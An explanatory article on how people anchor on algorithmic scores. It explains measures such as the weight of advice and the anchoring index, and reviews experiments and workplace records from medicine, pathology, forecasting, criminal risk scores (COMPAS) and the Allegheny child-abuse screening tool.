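# Anchoring on algorithmic scores: how far people depart from a model's number, and what that does to accuracy

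## What does it mean to anchor on an algorithm's score?

Anchoring is the tendency of people's numerical judgements to shift toward a number they have already seen. Often a statistical model supplies that number (a risk score, a price, a sales forecast) and a person makes the final judgement. The person's answer then usually falls between the one they would have given alone and the model's number.

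In an illustrative case, a general practitioner reads the file of a patient with symptoms that could point to bowel cancer and estimates that 40 out of 100 such patients would have the disease. After seeing a risk calculator's score of 70, she rereads the file and settles on 55. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) describes a study in which 157 British GPs each faced this situation with twenty hypothetical patients, using scores from QCancer, a calculator that British practices have in their software.

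The doctor's 40 is the initial estimate, I. The calculator's 70 is the recommendation, R, which here means any number a model shows to the person who decides. The doctor's 55 is the final judgement, F. To judge whether she moved too far or not far enough, we would also need to know how accurate she and the calculator are.

### From the wheel to the score

The best-known demonstration of anchoring used a wheel of fortune rather than a model's score. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants, having rigged it to stop at 10 or 65. Each participant first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among participants who saw 10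 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people anchor because they start from the number in front of them, adjust it, and stop too early. People can also produce the starting number themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and another group the same product in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 and 512 (the correct answer is 40,320), presumably because the students multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated from there. So the GP's own 40 can act as an anchor too. A rival account attributes the effect to memory. When people consider whether 65 could be right, they recall facts that would fit 65, and those facts are still on their minds when they estimate.

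Although a wheel carries no information about the United Nations, some participants may have taken its number as a hint. The effect did not appear in a few later experiments that used openly random anchors, drawn with a die or a spreadsheet's random-number button. Expertise does not reliably protect against anchoring. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments* (2007), doctors put the chance of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, at 23 percent after a low irrelevant number and at 53 percent after a high one.

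A model's score is a different kind of anchor because it does carry information. The GPs in the informed half of the experiment by Pálfi and colleagues read that QCancer rests on the records of 2.5 million patients, and that in a validation study it told cancer patients from others correctly about 90 percent of the time. A doctor who ignores a number like that throws away evidence. With the wheel, any movement towards the number is a mistake, whereas with a decent score it is usually a mistake not to move at all. (Whether "bias" is then the right word for the pull is a matter of dispute.)

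Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm less weight than its accuracy warrants, or less than an equally accurate human source. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) noted that experts and lay people often choose an inferior human's forecast over a superior algorithm's. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight when it supposedly comes from an algorithm than when it supposedly comes from a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) introduced the term in *Algorithm Appreciation*.

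The same behaviour can count as both algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion, depending on the comparison. According to Pálfi and colleagues, participants in a series of perceptual and forecasting tasks run by Logg and colleagues moved 35 to 45 percent of the way towards algorithmic advice, which was further than they moved towards human advice. If the algorithm was the better estimator, this was appreciation compared with how they treated human advisers, but aversion compared with what the algorithm's accuracy warranted. Logg and colleagues also found that appreciation weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and that experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

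Automation bias means accepting automated output despite available evidence against it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, treat anchoring as one facet of automation bias, but it helps to separate the two because people can also anchor on a correct number. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true value, because a common DNA test needs at least that share. They recorded automation bias when an expert was correct alone but wrong after seeing a wrong estimate from the model, however far the expert moved. Suppose the true value is 28, and an expert who says 30 alone changes the estimate to 24 after the model shows 20. This counts as automation bias, though the expert moved by only six points. If the true value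 is 30 and the expert follows the model from 30 up to 50, the error is far larger but does not count, because every number is above 25.

### Measuring the pull

The simplest measure is the deviation, F − R. For the GP it is 55 − 70 = −15, which is negative because she ended below the score. The absolute deviation ignores the sign, so hers is 15. The choice between the two matters when averaging over many cases, because one doctor at −15 and another at +15 have an average deviation of zero, although neither followed the score.

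Deviation can be calculated from just two numbers, the model's score and the person's final estimate, and a company or a court often has both on file. But it doesn't measure how far the score moved the person's estimate. If the score is 70, a doctor who would have said 55 without seeing it has the same deviation of −15 as a doctor who moved up from 40 to 55 after seeing it.

Some records contain decisions but no numerical estimates. In these records, an override is a decision that differs from the algorithm's recommendation, and adherence is the share of decisions that match it. People's estimates can change a lot without changing their decisions. The doctors in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments* gave estimates of embolism risk that differed by 30 points depending on the anchor, but they chose the same treatments under both anchors. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve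 risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022) reports a similar result with a real algorithm. After seeing the score, the 157 GPs changed their inclination to refer the patient 26 percent of the time, but switched their decision only 3 percent of the time. A study that counts overrides can therefore give a quite different impression of a model's influence than a study that measures estimates.

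To capture movement, researchers use the weight of advice:

w = (F − I) / (R − I)

The numerator is how far the person moved, and the denominator is the gap between the initial estimate and the recommendation. The size of that gap, ignoring its sign, is called the advice distance. The GP moved 15 points across a gap of 30, so w = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person didn't move, and a weight of 1 means they fully adopted the recommendation. A negative weight means they moved away from it, and a weight above 1 means they went past it.

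Solving the formula for F gives

F = (1 − w)I + wR

which for the GP is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 70 = 55. In this form the final judgement is a weighted average of the person's number and the model's. One benchmark follows from it. If the adviser is a random member of the same population as the person who decides, Pálfi and colleagues note, a plain average of the two numbers maximises accuracy, so w should be 0.5. A validated model is not a random colleague, and 0.5 has no special standing when one of the two estimators is clearly better.

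The weighted average also has a regression form, which estimates the weights from many judgements at once. Rosbach and colleagues fitted

F = b₀ + b₁I + b₂R + u + e

The coefficient b₁ corresponds to 1 − w and b₂ to w, but they need not add up to one. The constant b₀ measures a general tendency to answer high or low, u measures each participant's own tendency, and e is the remaining error. If every doctor moved exactly halfway to the model's number every time, the fit would give b₀ = 0 and b₁ = b₂ = 0.5, and the result for the GP's file would again be 55. The regression doesn't divide by R − I, so cases in which the person and the model already agreed can stay in the data.

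The anchoring index comes from the older psychological work and compares groups:

anchoring index = (average F in the high-anchor group − average F in the low-anchor group) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose a group of doctors would all estimate 40 for a file on their own. Half of them, chosen at random, see a score of 70 and the other half see 30, and each doctor moves halfway from 40 to the score. The first half then average 55 and the second half 35, so the anchoring index is (55 − 35) / (70 − 30) = 0.5. This equals the weight of advice, w, because each group's average is (1 − w) times its average initial estimate plus w times the score it saw. Random assignment makes the average initial estimates the same, apart from chance, so they cancel in the subtraction, and dividing by the difference between the scores leaves w. The equality fails if people give high scores a different weight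 from low ones.

For the wheel, using medians instead of averages, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. Jacowitz and Kahneman standardized the measurement in 1995. In their procedure, a calibration group answers the questions without an anchor, and the experimenters set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers so that they are about equally extreme across questions. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), which applies the index to language models, gives the usual value for humans as about 0.4 to 0.6.

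Studies don't all use the same formula for the "anchoring index", so comparing their results depends on knowing which one each study used. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) divides the distance from the estimate to the anchor by the distance from the true value to the anchor. Full adoption of the anchor then scores 0 and a correct answer scores 1, so 0.2 means a strong pull toward the anchor, whereas on the usual index it means a weak one.

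### Estimate first, or see the score first

Researchers run these experiments in two ways. One is the judge-advisor design, in which a person (the "judge") gives an initial estimate, sees a recommendation from the "advisor", and then gives a final judgement. The GP experiment followed this design closely. For each patient file, the doctors typed how many of 100 such patients they thought would have cancer, the narrowest range they were almost certain contained the answer, and how likely they were to refer the patient. They then saw the same file again with the algorithm's score and a reminder of their first answers. Doctors who wanted to keep those answers had to type them in again, so that nobody would keep them just to save effort.

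The alternative is to show the score with the file from the start. This is closer to much everyday work, where the score is already on the screen when the professional opens the case. But without an initial estimate, weight of advice can't be calculated for any individual. Asking people afterwards what they would have said won't recover that estimate, because by then they have seen the score.

A comparison between groups can replace the missing estimate. One option is to include a control group that sees no score. If doctors without the calculator give a file an average of 40, and doctors who see a score of 70 give an average of 55, the score moved the group by 15 of a possible 30 points. The other option is to alter the scores at random and compute the anchoring index. Both methods measure the effect only for the group as a whole. The average would be 55 if every doctor moved halfway from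 40 to 70, but also if half of them copied the 70 and the rest ignored it.

Estimate-first designs can tell those two apart, but they also give people a second anchor. Someone who has just typed 40 has a number of their own to defend, or at least to start from. Pálfi and colleagues list anchoring on one's own initial estimate among the standard explanations of why people discount advice, along with overconfidence and the fact that people know their own reasons but not the adviser's. A weight of 0.3 in such an experiment is therefore both weak anchoring on the model and strong anchoring on oneself. The same people might well have stayed closer to the score if they had seen it first. *Bias by Necessity* gives a hint of this, since anchors had a weaker effect when they came after the information about the item than when they came before it. However, its questions were general-knowledge ones,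 like the length of the Nile, and the numbers didn't come from a model.

### Where the measures mislead

The weight of advice is a ratio, and it becomes unstable when the initial estimate is close to the recommendation. A stray change of 3 points in the final judgement shifts the weight by 0.1 when the gap between them is 30 points, but by 3 when the gap is 1 point. When the two are equal, the weight is undefined because the denominator is zero.

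The usual remedy is to clip: researchers replace negative weights with 0 and weights above 1 with 1, and drop the undefined cases. Pálfi and colleagues clipped 3 percent of 3,140 responses and left out another 7 percent because the doctor's first estimate already matched the algorithm. Rosbach and colleagues point out that clipping can distort the mean and hide how strongly some people react. For their own analysis they used a normalised version that always stays between 0 and 1:

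|F − I| / (|F − R| + |F − I|)

The table puts a few invented cases through all of these.

| I | R | F | Deviation | Weight of advice | After clipping | Normalised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 55 | −15 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 70 | 30 | −40 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 70 | 85 | +15 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 69 | 70 | 72 | +2 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 70 | 70 | 65 | −5 | undefined | left out | 0.5 |

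The normalised version avoids impossible values by discarding direction, which Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge is a drawback. In the second row, the person moved away from the recommendation and still scores 0.2. More oddly, the formula gives exactly 0.5 whenever the initial estimate equals the recommendation and the person then changes their mind, as in the last row. This matters in their experiment because the experts gave their unaided estimates two weeks before the aided ones, and few people judging a tissue image by eye would give the same percentage twice. Some of what the formula counts as reliance on the model may therefore be ordinary inconsistency. The regression is the safer of their two analyses on this point.

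An average weight can also hide how much responses vary. The mean weight among the GPs was 0.54, but only 12 percent of the weights lay between 0.4 and 0.6. In 29 percent of responses the doctor kept the original estimate, and in 27 percent the doctor adopted the algorithm's number. Rounding may explain a little of this, since answers had to be whole numbers and many of the files carried a low risk. For example, a doctor who estimates 2 and then sees a score of 1 can only keep 2 or switch to 1. But the average gap between doctor and algorithm was 16.5 points, so rounding cannot account for most of it.

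The result also depends on how you average the responses. The doctors moved 10.2 points towards the algorithm on average, and the average gap was 16.5 points, which gives a ratio of 0.62. The mean weight was 0.54. Both figures are correct, but the mean weight counts every usable response equally, however small the gap, while the ratio gives large gaps more influence. If the harm comes from large errors, 0.62 is arguably more useful, but most papers report the mean weight.

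The last difficulty, and the most serious for anyone who works from records, is that a person and a model using the same facts will tend to agree even if neither influences the other. The GP files contained only information that QCancer can use, so a doctor and the calculator had the same age, symptoms and risk factors. Suppose a hospital's records show a score of 70 and a doctor's judgement of 68. The deviation is −2 whether she moved up from 40 after seeing the score or already had 68 in mind. A high adherence rate can also reflect this kind of agreement rather than influence. Regression doesn't fully solve the problem. Rosbach and colleagues warn that when initial estimates and recommendations rise and fall together, regression can't easily separate their contributions.

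An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly raising or lowering the score by a few points. The change is then unrelated to the patient, so any difference between the groups' answers beyond chance must come from the number they saw. Researchers have done this with COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending.

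## How closely do final judgements follow the score in experiments?

In most experiments, people move roughly halfway from their own estimate to the model's, with average weights of advice mostly between about 0.35 and 0.65. People usually move less for advice from another person, for which Rosbach and colleagues give a typical weight of about 0.3. But an average of 0.5 can come from very different kinds of behaviour, and in some of these experiments part of the apparent movement would probably have happened without the score.

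### The average weight

The pathology experts in the study by Rosbach and colleagues judged the same 20 tissue images twice, first alone and then two weeks later with help from a detection model. The model gave a figure for the percentage of tumour cells and marked the cells it had detected. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The experts saw real errors from a working model, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and clearly off on many of the others.

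In the regression of the aided estimates, the expert's own earlier estimate had a coefficient of 0.55 and the model's prediction had one of 0.44. Ignoring the constant, an expert who estimated 40 alone and then saw a prediction of 20 would give a second estimate of about 31. The coefficients were 0.57 and 0.41 without the countdown, and 0.50 and 0.48 with it. The mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points in the first round to 11.7 in the second on images without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 on images with one.

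The 0.44 is close to the mean weight of 0.54 that Pálfi and colleagues found among British GPs in 2022, but it probably overstates the model's influence. Suppose the true share of tumour cells is 40%, an expert first estimates 60%, and the model shows 42%. Two weeks later she looks at the image again, ignores the model, and estimates 45%. She has moved 15 of the 18 points towards the model's number, but only because she re-examined the image. Over many images, this would give the model a positive coefficient even if every expert ignored it, because the model's numbers and the experts' second estimates both tend towards the truth. The study had no group that judged the images twice without the model, so we can't tell how large this effect is.

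The problem is smaller when people give both numbers in one sitting. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 participants in a university course play city managers. In each round, participants read a short description of a task, such as forecasting the number of applications to a municipal grant programme, and typed a forecast. They then saw a recommendation and typed a final forecast. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance, but the screen attributed them to the city's own decision-support system ("enterprise AI"), an outside assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert.

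| Stated source | Pooled weight | 95% interval | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.71 | 0.44 |

Both columns of weights come from the same rounds, and they put the three sources in opposite orders. The mean weight is the clipped weight of advice, averaged over each person's rounds and then over people. The pooled weight is the single value of w that best fits all 138 final forecasts for a source. It amounts to an average in which each forecast counts in proportion to the square of its advice distance. Take one forecast with a gap of 10 and a weight of 0.2, and another with a gap of 100 and a weight of 0.7. The plain mean is 0.45, but the pooled weight is

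(10² × 0.2 + 100² × 0.7) / (10² + 100²) ≈ 0.70

so the forecast with the large gap decides almost everything. That the pooled weights are higher than the means for all three sources implies that these participants covered a larger share of the gap when the gap was large. The GPs did the same to a lesser extent, which is why their ratio of total movement to total gap (0.62) exceeded their mean weight.

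The high figure for enterprise AI is weak evidence that people trust an employer's system more than their own assistant. The figure rose from 0.65 to 0.70 when Liu and Sinchaisri added back five participants they had excluded from the main analysis, a large change for so few people. Participants also saw the sources in the same order, each with a different task, so any difference between the rows might come from the tasks.

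A weight can also be read as a statement about relative accuracy. Suppose a person believes that her own estimate has error variance s² and the recommendation has error variance t², and that the two errors are independent. The combination with the smallest expected squared error weights each number by the inverse of its variance, which gives

w = r / (1 + r), where r = s² / t²

A weight of 0.5 means that she considers the two equally accurate. At 0.65, r is about 1.9, and since the typical error is the square root of the variance, she acts as if her own typical error were some 1.4 times the recommendation's. At 0.38 she acts as if it were about 0.8 times as large. The two summaries of the enterprise-AI rounds thus imply opposite views about who is the better forecaster. (Nothing in the data shows that people reason this way, and a person who splits the difference out of politeness or habit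 would also score 0.5.)

When participants saw both AI recommendations at once, the fitted weights were 0.37 for enterprise AI, 0.28 for personal AI and 0.35 for their own initial forecast. Adding a second recommendation therefore reduced the weight that the first would have had, but participants still gave about a third of the weight to their own forecast.

Later rounds of the game show how much accuracy people can lose by holding on to their own forecasts. In some of these rounds, Liu and Sinchaisri set the enterprise recommendation on the opposite side of the true outcome from the personal AI's, at the same distance. A participant who averaged the two recommendations and ignored her own forecast would have been exactly right. The final forecasts were still off by 24.9 on average, on a scale that ran up to 1,000. With the weights from the earlier rounds, the error that participants carried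 over from their own forecasts comes to about 21 points, and the error from weighting the two recommendations unequally to about 5. (The two can partly cancel, so they need not add up to the total.) Participants could not have known how the researchers had set the numbers, so it would be harsh to call this a mistake, but it does show that people can lose accuracy without relying too heavily on either machine.

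### People who move and people who don't

The same fitted weights predict individual forecasts badly. Their predictions differ from participants' forecasts in those rounds by 30 points on average, which is more than the forecasts differed from the true values. An average weight describes a group, and a much larger experiment on ages shows more about how individuals behave.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 160 photographs of faces to 377 Americans recruited online. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the way the AI arrives at its advice.) For each face, participants stated the probability that the person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then said whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and participants could revise their probability. Because the advice was a phrase, it provides no R for the weight-of-advice formula, but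 one can still observe who revised their probability and by how much.

Participants left their probability unchanged in 78.6 percent of cases. Of the 377 participants, 32 never changed an answer in 160 rounds, 302 changed some answers but fewer than half, and 43 changed at least half.

Much of this lack of movement makes sense. Someone who is already 90 percent sure that a face is over 21 learns little from being told that it is more likely over 21, and in such cases people moved by less than one point on average. They moved more when the advice contradicted them. Participants who had put the probability that the face was over 21 at 10 percent or less, and then heard "over 21", went from 2.5 to 31.8 percent on average. Those at 90 percent or more who heard "under 21" fell from 97.6 to 77.6 percent. But when the advice contradicted an estimate that was only just on the other side of 50 percent,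 the average movement was about 8 points.

A person who updated by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, would have done nearly the reverse. The AI announced "over 21" for about 83 percent of the faces that were over 21 and 30 percent of those that were not, so the announcement should multiply the odds that a face is over 21 by about 2.75. That raises a probability of 2.5 percent to about 7 percent, and one of 45 percent to about 69 percent. By this calculation, people moved far too much when they had been nearly certain and too little when they had been unsure. However, the calculation assumes that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to what the person saw in the photograph, which is doubtful because both judged the same face. It also treats people's first answers as accurate probabilities. Those answers fell on the correct side of 50 percent only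 61.8 percent of the time, so many people who claimed to be nearly certain had no good reason to be, and a large move back towards the middle may have been a sensible correction.

To compare individuals, Kovach and colleagues fitted a rule with a threshold. After hearing "over 21", a person whose probability p is already above some personal threshold T does nothing. A person below the threshold moves part of the way up to it:

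new probability = p + a(T − p)

The share a is the person's "AI weight". Across the whole dataset, T was about 68 percent for the "over 21" advice and a was about 0.41. A participant at 20 percent would move up by 0.41 × 48, or about 20 points, to 40, while a participant at 80 percent would not move. When fitted separately for each person, the AI weight averaged 0.34. The AI weight measures movement towards a threshold inferred from the person's own behaviour, and it applies only when the advice contradicts them. A weight of advice is a different quantity, so the gap between 0.34 and the pathologists' 0.44 doesn't show that the pathologists were more trusting.

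The AI's advice was right 76.3 percent of the time, more often than the first answers of 98 percent of the participants. Participants' revised answers were right 66.2 percent of the time. Nearly all participants would have done better to follow the advice more often, at least if an answer counts as right when it falls on the correct side of 50 percent.

People can also give a recommendation no weight by never looking at it. Most experiments show everyone the number, but in ten rounds of the city game participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's forecast. With a four-character code, they obtained it in 50.7 percent of rounds. With a ten-character code and eight seconds to type it, they tried in 42 percent of rounds and succeeded in 19.6 percent. Across the ten rounds, 20 of the 69 participants never obtained the forecast and three obtained it every time. In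 an office where staff must log in to see the score, a weight measured among people who were shown it automatically would overstate its influence.

### Altering the score

In the last four rounds of the city game, Liu and Sinchaisri randomly shuffled the enterprise recommendations, so different people saw different numbers for the same task. They used this to compare the accuracy of the final forecasts, not to measure how far the numbers had shifted them. The COMPAS experiments, published in 2019, measured that shift by altering the scores. They are old for the field, and COMPAS is a conventional risk score of the kind that predates today's AI systems, but they are still useful because the newer studies leave the size of the shift partly open.

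In the first of two experiments, the researchers recruited 225 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker read profiles of 40 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, which listed race, sex, age, charge and criminal record. The workers gave each defendant a risk score and predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. A third of the workers saw only the profiles. Another third also saw the real COMPAS scores. The rest saw the scores with a written warning, based on wording from the Wisconsin Supreme Court, that some studies had questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk. Workers earned one dollar, plus two more if they got over 65 percent of the predictions right.

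Workers were right 54.2 percent of the time without the score, 51.0 percent with it, and 53.5 percent with both the score and the warning. None of these differences was statistically significant. COMPAS alone was right 65.0 percent of the time, so workers who copied its prediction would have gained about 11 percentage points and had a fair chance of the bonus. The results leave little room for a real benefit from showing the score. The 95 percent interval for its effect, calculated from the reported p-value of 0.146, runs from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 1.

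The researchers suggested that people and COMPAS judge defendants so similarly that neither has much to add to the other, but this is hard to reconcile with an 11-point difference in accuracy. The second experiment rules out another possible explanation, that the workers ignored the scores, at least for their ratings.

In the second experiment, one group of workers saw the same 40 defendants with COMPAS scores lowered by 3 points, and another saw them with scores raised by 3, with all scores kept between 0 and 10. The average rating was 3.88 in the group shown lowered scores (95 percent interval 3.39 to 4.36) and 5.96 in the group shown raised scores (5.36 to 6.56), a difference of 2.08 points. The first group's mean was about 35 percent below the second's, rather than the 42.3 percent in the published account.

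The strength of this pull depends on the gap between the two scores, which varied between defendants. For a defendant with a true score of 5, the groups saw 2 and 8, a gap of 6. Scores could not go above 10, so the gap was 4 for a true score of 9 (6 and 10) and 3 for a true score of 10 (7 and 10). The anchoring index divides the difference in ratings by the gap, so the same difference gives a higher index when the gap is narrower. The difference of 2.08 would give an index of 0.35 if every gap had been 6, and 0.69 if every gap had been 3.

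The reported index averaged 56.71 percent over the 40 defendants, in the upper part of the possible range. If the ratings differed by about the same amount for every defendant, the gaps would have to average around 3.7 points, which would require a sample mostly of people with extreme scores. The index could also be high if the ratings differed most where the gaps were narrowest. A safer estimate is that the scores pulled ratings by between a third and two thirds of the gap, a range that also contains most of the weights from the 2026 experiments.

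Scores changed ratings in the second experiment but did not improve the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions in the first. Both results can be true because a worker who raises a rating from 6 to 8 may have expected a new crime either way, just as Kostopoulou and colleagues' GPs often changed their inclination to refer a patient without changing the decision. Workers who do change their prediction may also do so in the wrong cases. When asked afterwards how they had used the scores, some workers said they had ignored them, some said they had relied on them heavily, and others said they had started from them or used them to check their own view.

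### When the recommendation is wrong

Following recommendations helps only if people follow the good ones more often than the bad ones, or if good ones are common enough. In the pathology experiment, the experts switched to the model's side of the 25 percent threshold in 67 of 560 aided estimates. They corrected an earlier mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in the other 38. Rosbach and colleagues report those 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7 percent.

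The 7 percent is a share of all aided estimates, including the many in which this kind of error could not occur because the model was right or the expert was already wrong. The share must have been higher among cases in which an expert who was right saw a wrong prediction. But some of the 38 harmful changes would have happened anyway, on a second look at a borderline image. There were 29 helpful changes, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Average error fell even though harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones, presumably because most of the improvement came from estimates that moved closer to the truth without crossing the 25 percent line. That improvement would not have helped a laboratory that only needs to know whether a sample passes 25 percent.

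Rosbach and colleagues split the estimates by whether the model's prediction was nearer to the truth than the expert's first estimate. Where it was nearer, the model's prediction had a coefficient of 0.74 and the expert's first estimate 0.26. Where it was further away, the coefficients were 0.30 and 0.64. Experts who ignored the model and looked again would produce the same pattern, so the difference doesn't establish that they recognised bad advice. A second estimate tends to be nearer the truth than a bad first one, and so nearer to the model's prediction when that prediction is accurate. The 0.30 is more informative, because in those cases moving towards the truth would tend to favour the expert's first estimate over the model's prediction. It suggests that the experts gave some weight even to predictions worse than their own.

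Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, avoided the difficulty by controlling the quality of the advice. Their three experiments had about 1,500 Mechanical Turk workers in total. For each of ten photographs of crowds, ranging from 15 to 5,000 people, participants guessed the number of people, received advice, and guessed again. In the first two experiments the advice was always the correct number. In the third it was correct for half the photographs and exactly twice the correct number for the rest.

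Participants gave the doubled numbers less weight, by about 0.11 when the advice supposedly came from a crowd of other people and a little over 0.14 when it came from an algorithm. But the gap between good and bad advice shrank by 0.146 on the difficult photographs, which removes most or all of it. This is unsurprising, because it is easy to see that a picture of 15 people does not contain 30 but hard to tell 5,000 people from 10,000. People thus lose the ability to discount bad advice when a task is hard enough for them to need help.

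### What raises and lowers the weight

People also give advice more weight in general when the task is harder. In the first of these crowd-counting experiments, participants gave advice about 0.15 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones. All the advice in that experiment was correct, so the extra weight made their answers more accurate.

The stated source of the number also affected how much weight people gave it, though less. Participants saw the same number attributed either to "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or to the average guess of 5,000 other people. The algorithm label added about 0.11 to the weight in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second. The label's effect was nearly 0.04 larger on hard photographs in all three experiments. In the second experiment, where each participant received both kinds of advice, the label made no significant difference on easy photographs.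 The greater weight given to the algorithm is consistent with the algorithm appreciation that Logg and colleagues described, but Bogert and colleagues note that earlier studies had found that difficulty either didn't affect people's preference for algorithms or had the opposite effect. In the city game of 2026, the mean weights for the two AI sources and the human expert didn't differ significantly, but that experiment was too small and its order too rigid to show that the label no longer matters.

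Time pressure seems to increase reliance on the model. Under the countdown, the pathologists' coefficient for the model rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and their normalised reliance score from 0.48 to 0.54. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues had found a similar effect with predictions of student performance in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), but Rosbach and colleagues also cite work in which people under time pressure relied on automation less. In their own study, experts gave up 19 correct estimates for wrong ones with the countdown and 19 without it. The average error in these cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points against 19.4), but with so few cases and such widely scattered errors, chance could explain the difference.

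More experienced pathologists had lower reliance scores. Rosbach and colleagues sorted their experts into four groups, from under 5 years in the field to over 15, and the normalised score fell by 0.06 with each step up, or 0.18 from the least to the most experienced group. Experienced pathologists may trust themselves more. But ordinary inconsistency also raises the score, so it would fall if they simply gave steadier answers from one round to the next. Relying less was not necessarily wise, since the aided estimates were on average better than the unaided ones.

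The relationship between experts' confidence and their reliance on the model depended on when they reported their confidence. Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the model slightly less, by 0.03 for each step on a five-point scale. Those who were more confident in their aided estimates had relied on it more, by 0.08 a step. In the second case, reliance is at least as likely to have increased confidence as the reverse, because a person whose answer ends up close to the model's has a reason to feel sure of it.

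Results were similar in the age experiment, which had many more participants. Those who rated the AI's accuracy 20 points higher gave it about 0.07 more weight, and those who were 20 points more confident in their own first answers gave it about 0.06 less. These ratings came from a survey at the end of the session, so they may partly describe what people had just done. However, Kovach and colleagues told a randomly chosen half of participants that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time and better than most people, and repeated its hit rates with every recommendation. These participants updated in much the same way as those who had heard nothing about its accuracy. At the end, they estimated the AI's overall accuracy at 68 percent, compared with 67 percent in the other group. The information may have failed to change behaviour because it hardly changed what people believed.

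### Who took part

Most of these participants were online workers or students with a dollar or two, or part of a course mark, at stake. They worked fast. In the age experiment, the median participant gave a first answer after 4 seconds and a final one after 7. These conditions could bias the weight in either direction, because copying the number and keeping the first answer both save effort. Data cleaning also affects the results. In their first experiment, Bogert and colleagues removed 14 people who had always ignored or always copied the advice, whereas Kovach and colleagues kept the 32 who never changed their answers. Removing people at the extremes makes participants look more inclined to average their own answer with the advice than they were.

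Studies of experts, by contrast, have participants who know the task, but few of them. Rosbach and colleagues recruited 28 participants through a professional network. Only two had less than five years' experience, so the lower end of the experience trend is based on just those two. The participants also worked without the clinical information that normally comes with a sample, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

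Some older evidence suggests that the online results might carry over to professionals. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents and business students value the same house after reading either a high or a low asking price. The anchoring index was 41 percent for the agents and 48 percent for the students. The researchers who ran the COMPAS experiments cited this result as a reason to expect that judges and parole officers would respond to altered scores much as online workers did. However, an asking price is a seller's opening bid, and estate agents valuing a house don't have to weigh a stranger's criminal record or answer to a court.

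## Do professionals stay close to the score in their daily work?

Professionals face pressures at work that experiments leave out. A wrong decision may leave a child in danger or a hotel half empty, and they may have to explain it to a supervisor. They also see the same tool's output day after day, talk about it with colleagues, and have other work to do. Any of this could move their decisions closer to the score or further from it.

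Workplace records show real decisions, but professionals may agree with a model because they relied on the same facts, rather than because its score influenced them. To separate these explanations, researchers look for situations where the model's output changes but the case does not, such as a software fault, the introduction of a tool, an update to its formula, or a cutoff at which one more point changes the recommendation.

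How closely professionals follow the score varies widely between workplaces. When hotel managers changed a price, they usually copied the recommendation exactly, but on most days they changed nothing. Judges in Virginia followed fewer than half of the recommendations to divert a defendant from the usual jail or prison term. Most of the data are from before 2022, and none of the tools is a general-purpose AI system like today's.

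### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to the hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on public records about everyone involved, such as earlier welfare contacts and criminal history. It estimates how likely the county is to place each child outside the home and how likely someone is to call about that child again. The tool turns each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool also shows a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

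For some time after the launch, the live database queries wrongly returned zeros for some inputs, so screeners saw scores based on incomplete histories. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the inputs to find the score each screener should have seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The data covered 11,802 reports and excluded those the county was legally required to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

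The screeners clearly took the tool into account. After its launch they chose different reports to investigate, though the share they investigated stayed at about 45 percent, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for. Among reports whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent, with a jump in the month of the launch. They investigated low- and moderate-risk reports less often.

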